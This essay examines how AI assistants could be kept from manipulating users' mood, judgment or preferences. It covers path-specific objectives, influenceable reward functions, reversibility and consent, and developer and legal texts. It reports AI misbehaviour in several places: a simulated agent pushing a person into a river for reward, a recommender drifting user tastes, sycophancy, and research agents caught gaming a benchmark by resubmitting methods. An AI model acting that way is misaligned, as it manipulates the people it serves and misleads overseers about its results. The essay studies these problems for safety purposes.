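An AI assistant could lift a depressed woman's mood by helping her find a good doctor, or by telling her every evening how wonderful she is. If both raised her mood equally, a target based on mood would score them the same. A developer who objects to the flattery has to restrict how the system gets its results. The system might get no credit for changing her mood or judgment directly. Her approval might count only if the system did not produce it. Or the system might have to ask her first and prefer steps she can undo. All these rules prevent abuses, but applied strictly, they would also block treatments that people have good reason to want.

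### No credit for direct changes

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) worked out how to remove a system's incentive to interfere with a given part of the world. They call a part "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by changing it deliberately. Political beliefs are an example, since few of us would trust a company to list the beliefs its users should hold.

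Suppose an assistant's score is the woman's rating of her life. It can raise that rating by several routes:

- It suggests a choir, she makes friends there, her mood improves, and she gives a higher rating.
- It flatters her, her mood improves, and she gives a higher rating.
- It persuades her to expect less from life, and she gives a higher rating.

The system can have an incentive to control her expectations only if a route runs from its actions, through her expectations, to its score. Developers can't stop conversations from affecting what she expects, but they can calculate the score as if they had not. They choose a default action d, such as saying nothing, and estimate what her expectations would have been after it. The credit for any action a is then

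credit(a) = U(a, Z_d)

where U is the score and Z_d is the delicate part of the world as it would have been under the default. The action keeps its other effects, so the system still gains by suggesting the choir, but gains nothing by lowering her expectations.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, they score the agent as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, and the rule does not make it stop to help.

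The method therefore removes a motive for causing harm, but the harm may still happen. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) presents a formal model of intention in which a system intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome lies on a route from its decision to its goal. An outcome off that route can still occur as a side effect.

In a second test, a simulated recommender had the side effect of making users more interested in whatever it showed them. The restriction slowed but did not stop this drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only where accidental influence is unlikely to do much damage. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust, because people already meet influences from many directions. A lonely person's attachment to a chatbot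 may be easier to influence.

Mood is harder to handle than expectations because we want some changes in it to count. In the invented scores below, joining a choir adds 2 points through the friendships and 3 through the better mood they bring. Flattery and treatment for depression each add 6 points by raising mood directly.

| What the assistant does | Ordinary score | No credit for any change in mood | No credit for direct changes in mood |
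|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters her | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps her join a choir | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Helps her get treatment for depression | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking only the direct route gives the right result for flattery and the choir. The system still has an incentive to improve her mood through her friendships, which we want here. But it gets no more reward for treatment that works directly on her mood than for flattery, although she may need the treatment badly.

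Someone also has to decide which routes are direct. A good joke affects mood about as directly as a compliment, and most people would not want an assistant that had no reason to be funny. Farquhar and colleagues accept that deciding what is delicate is an ethical choice. They add that designers would need a causal diagram of the situation and some way to observe states such as beliefs. When the system acts over more than one step, designers usually can't measure the effects the method requires from experiments alone, so they would have to estimate them in a simulation or make further assumptions.

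### Approval that the system did not produce

A system can also raise its score by changing the person who does the scoring. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes the idea and would score the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, converting him gives a positive total by the third exposure.

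One remedy is to count approval only when it reflects values that the intervention did not create. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose judgment counts and found a serious weakness in each.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making them easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
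| The person's at the start | The system holds them to views they have outgrown |
| What they would have thought at each moment without the system | The system can't help them improve their judgment, and some bad influence remains |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence on it allowed | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays |
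| The version of the person that the designer considers right | The designer has to know which version that is |
| Every version the person could become | Often no action satisfies them all |

Judging by the person's views at the start would protect Bob but fail Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. The system encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it, and the system keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved. This standard could also fail a therapy patient who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, because a chatbot that respects his starting views will reinforce those patterns.

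The last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A way of acting is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(acting) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ

where θ is any state of mind the person could reach and EU_θ is the expected value of the result as judged from that state. Among the options that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This rules out converting Bob, because the present Bob objects. It also rules out leaving him alone once he is a conspiracy theorist, if leaving him alone means anything other than doing nothing at all. In his case, only inaction passes.

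A better formula would not solve this, because the same scores can describe a welcome change. Suppose a man dreads therapy and would score the first session at −100, but comes to value it and scores later sessions at +100. He has the same scores as Bob. We approve of his change of mind but not Bob's because of what we know about therapy and conspiracy theories, and that information isn't in the scores.

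A workable rule has to be looser. It could count approval people give before the change or after its effects have worn off, and treat approval given under its influence as weak evidence. That would stop a system from moving someone into a simulation and then citing their contentment as justification. But it would undervalue the gratitude of a man who expected nothing to help his depression but recovered after his family persuaded him to try treatment. His gratitude may depend on the mood the treatment produced, yet a system that ignored thousands of such patients would learn very little about which treatments work. It would need other evidence, such as whether they went back to work, what their families noticed, and how they compared with patients given a sham treatment.

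### Asking first and keeping a way back

If nobody can be sure which approval to trust, it makes sense to begin with steps that people can undo. Suppose a treatment has a 40% chance of improving a woman's mood by 3 points a month and a 60% chance of worsening it by 2. If she had to commit to a year, her expected gain would be

12 × (0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2) = 0

If she can stop after the first month when it makes her worse, her expected gain is

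0.4 × 36 − 0.6 × 2 = 13.2

The treatment is no better in the second case. All of the gain comes from being able to stop.

This rule works well for the lifelong mood pill, since someone could take it for a month, stop for a month and then decide. It also counts heavily against Nozick's machine, because nobody inside would think of leaving.

But the calculation assumes that she will notice the harm and want to stop, and engineered pleasure can interfere with both. The woman who spent whole days stimulating her thalamus could have put the device down at any time during those two years. Similarly, a person can easily end any one conversation with a chatbot, yet may find after a thousand that these conversations have replaced her friends. A step counts as reversible only if the person can stop in practice, and a planned break tests this better than the presence of an off switch does.

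A strict preference for reversible steps would also discourage some very good irreversible ones, such as teaching someone to read or surgically removing the cause of their pain. Asking first is impossible when a patient in agony has dementia too advanced to understand the question, so someone else has to decide for her. Even when people can answer, a system that benefits when they agree has an incentive to keep asking.

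### Wording that lets treatment through

Antidepressants, pain relief and DBS for depression all act on mood or experience directly, and patients often welcome them. A flat rule against direct changes would give a system no credit for helping anyone get them. A better rule might read:

*The system gets no credit for directly changing a person's mood or judgment unless that person understood the change and freely asked for it beforehand. They must be able to stop, with medical help if necessary, and have regular chances to reconsider. Approval that the change may itself have produced is not enough to justify continuing. If a person cannot decide, someone entitled to decide for them may do so.*

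Antidepressants pass if the patient knew what they were for and wanted to try them. The drug did not influence her request, though her depression may have. The words "with medical help" are needed because patients often have to reduce the dose gradually. At each review, her doctor can ask how she feels and how she is sleeping, working and getting on with other people.

Ordinary pain relief is the easiest case, since the patient asks while in pain and the effect wears off. Strong opioids need more care because a drug can make a patient want it more without making her like it more. Her first request is good evidence of what would help her. A request for a higher dose months later might reflect worse pain or come partly from the drug, so her doctor should look for other evidence before agreeing.

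With DBS, doctors can turn off the current but can't undo the brain surgery, so patients must consent beforehand to the surgery itself as well as to a trial of the current. The rule requires regular chances to reconsider but doesn't require regular breaks from treatment. Such breaks would be cruel to patients who become much worse with the current off, as two of Schlaepfer's patients did.

The wording doesn't mention illness, so it would not automatically exclude the Dutch patient who wanted to keep a setting that made her happy but left her compulsions unchanged. Her request would not be enough because she made it under the influence of the current. If she repeated it with the current off, and the setting was safe, the rule would allow it. A developer could restrict the exception to treating illness, but that would also exclude a healthy adult who had tried the mood pill, stopped, thought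 it over and still wanted it.

Flattery fails the test unless the person asks for it. Someone who wants a pep talk before an interview can have one.

### What developers and lawmakers have written

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic tries to give its general-access Claude models. Under this document, Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Claude should avoid sycophancy, and should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

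The passage includes a version of the rule about independent approval, since it limits acceptable reliance to the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". A programmer may be happy to receive code without learning to write it, for instance, but not if she has said that she wants to improve. The standard is sensible, but the passage doesn't specify when the reflection should take place, and a user who has confided in Claude every night for a year may reflect differently than she would have before. The warnings against flattery and manipulation cover part of the rule about direct changes. The passage on wellbeing does not require reversible steps, though it upholds users' right to decide about their own lives, which supports asking first.

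In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a reasonable measure for a tool that helps with spreadsheets but less so for a companion. OpenAI says it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but does not say here how much weight it gives return visits.

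The statement is stronger on leaving decisions to users. If a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her weigh the question and not answer it for her, an approach OpenAI calls "guiding—not deciding". Users also get reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI's overall test is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This test uses a standpoint that the chatbot did not create, but that standpoint belongs to someone other than the user, and relatives can be wrong about what is good for us.

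The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec commits the company to optimising answers for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves open who decides which time is beneficial. Under the Spec, models should avoid sycophancy by default, but users or developers can change this. According to The Decoder, the Spec calls for an assistant that is more like "a firm sounding board" than a sponge that gives out praise.

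Of these texts, the Spec states the clearest preference for reversible steps. It tells models to minimise irreversible actions, keep actions in proportion to the goal and avoid bad surprises, while still getting the task done. OpenAI presents this as guidance on the side effects of a model's actions in the world, such as those of an autonomous agent, but it would naturally extend to changes in the user. OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want models to pursue this goal autonomously. A model that follows this has less reason to improve someone's life against their wishes, even if its theory of wellbeing is good.

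Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This ban applies only if people then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

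This ban resembles the rule against directly changing someone's judgment, but it is much narrower. A chatbot that made a user slightly too fond of it, or pleasantly overconfident, would probably not meet the threshold for harm. The ban also does not require approval from an independent standpoint or a preference for reversible steps. It does avoid the problem with medical treatment, because under the Act's preamble it should not affect lawful treatment that meets medical standards, such as explicit consent.

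### Whether training changes behaviour

A written rule helps users only if training makes models follow it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, tested each one by training a small open model for about half an hour, and tried to improve its scores on several benchmarks at once. The sycophancy benchmarks measured whether a model with about two billion parameters gave in to a user's mistaken belief.

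Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. In conversations of up to five turns with an AI auditor, models trained with the chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison. Of the sycophancy methods, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so it did not need a stronger model to imitate.

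In single runs on sycophancy with different set-ups, the agents closed only 17% to 29% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. When Chen and colleagues made the agents look for more novel methods, the winning method did at least as well on the sycophancy benchmarks but worse with the auditor. A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The team reported none of the methods from those attempts.

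The team also tried a larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples prepared by Claude Sonnet 5, it scored 65% on an audit covering all ten behaviours. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full training. This result is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 chose its examples using the same kind of audit, so the comparison may favour its method.

OpenAI reports that its newer models follow the Model Spec better than older ones in its own tests. It attributes a small part of the difference to judging older models by more recent rules.

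These results are good evidence that training can make a model less likely to endorse a false statement. They provide much less evidence about cases such as a woman asking whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister, or a man talking to a chatbot every night instead of calling a friend. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. If a company reduced a model's sycophancy and then trained it on users' thumbs-up ratings, the flattery might return.
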